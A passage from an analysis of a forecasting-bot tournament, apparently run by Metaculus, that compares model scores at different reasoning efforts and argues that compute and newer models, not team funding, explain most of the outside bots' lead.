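| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 11.3 | 6.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 2.2 |

These scores are averages against the other in-house bots. A developer can therefore gain two to seven points by paying for more computation, without changing the scaffold. Seven points would be most of the lead that the best scaffolds had over the plain GPT-5 bot that fall.

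Reasoning effort can't account for the whole lead, because the best single-prompt bot in spring used the high setting and 17 outside bots finished ahead of it. Newer models could explain some of it. The ten highest-placed outside developers who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4, which none of Metaculus's twelve best in-house bots ran. But newer models don't always forecast better. With the single prompt at high effort, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1, although the difference was within the noise, and using one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models did not correlate with success.

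Calling the winners "better-funded" is also misleading. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in spring, and team size did not correlate with score. One of the top developers spent $1.40 a question, or roughly $490 for a fall season of about 350 questions, while a developer who spent $0.50 a question would have paid $175. A few hundred dollars would buy most of the computation that separated them, and Metaculus could afford to match that budget. It could run its single prompt 28 times per question on the season's newest model and enter the result alongside the scaffolded bots.
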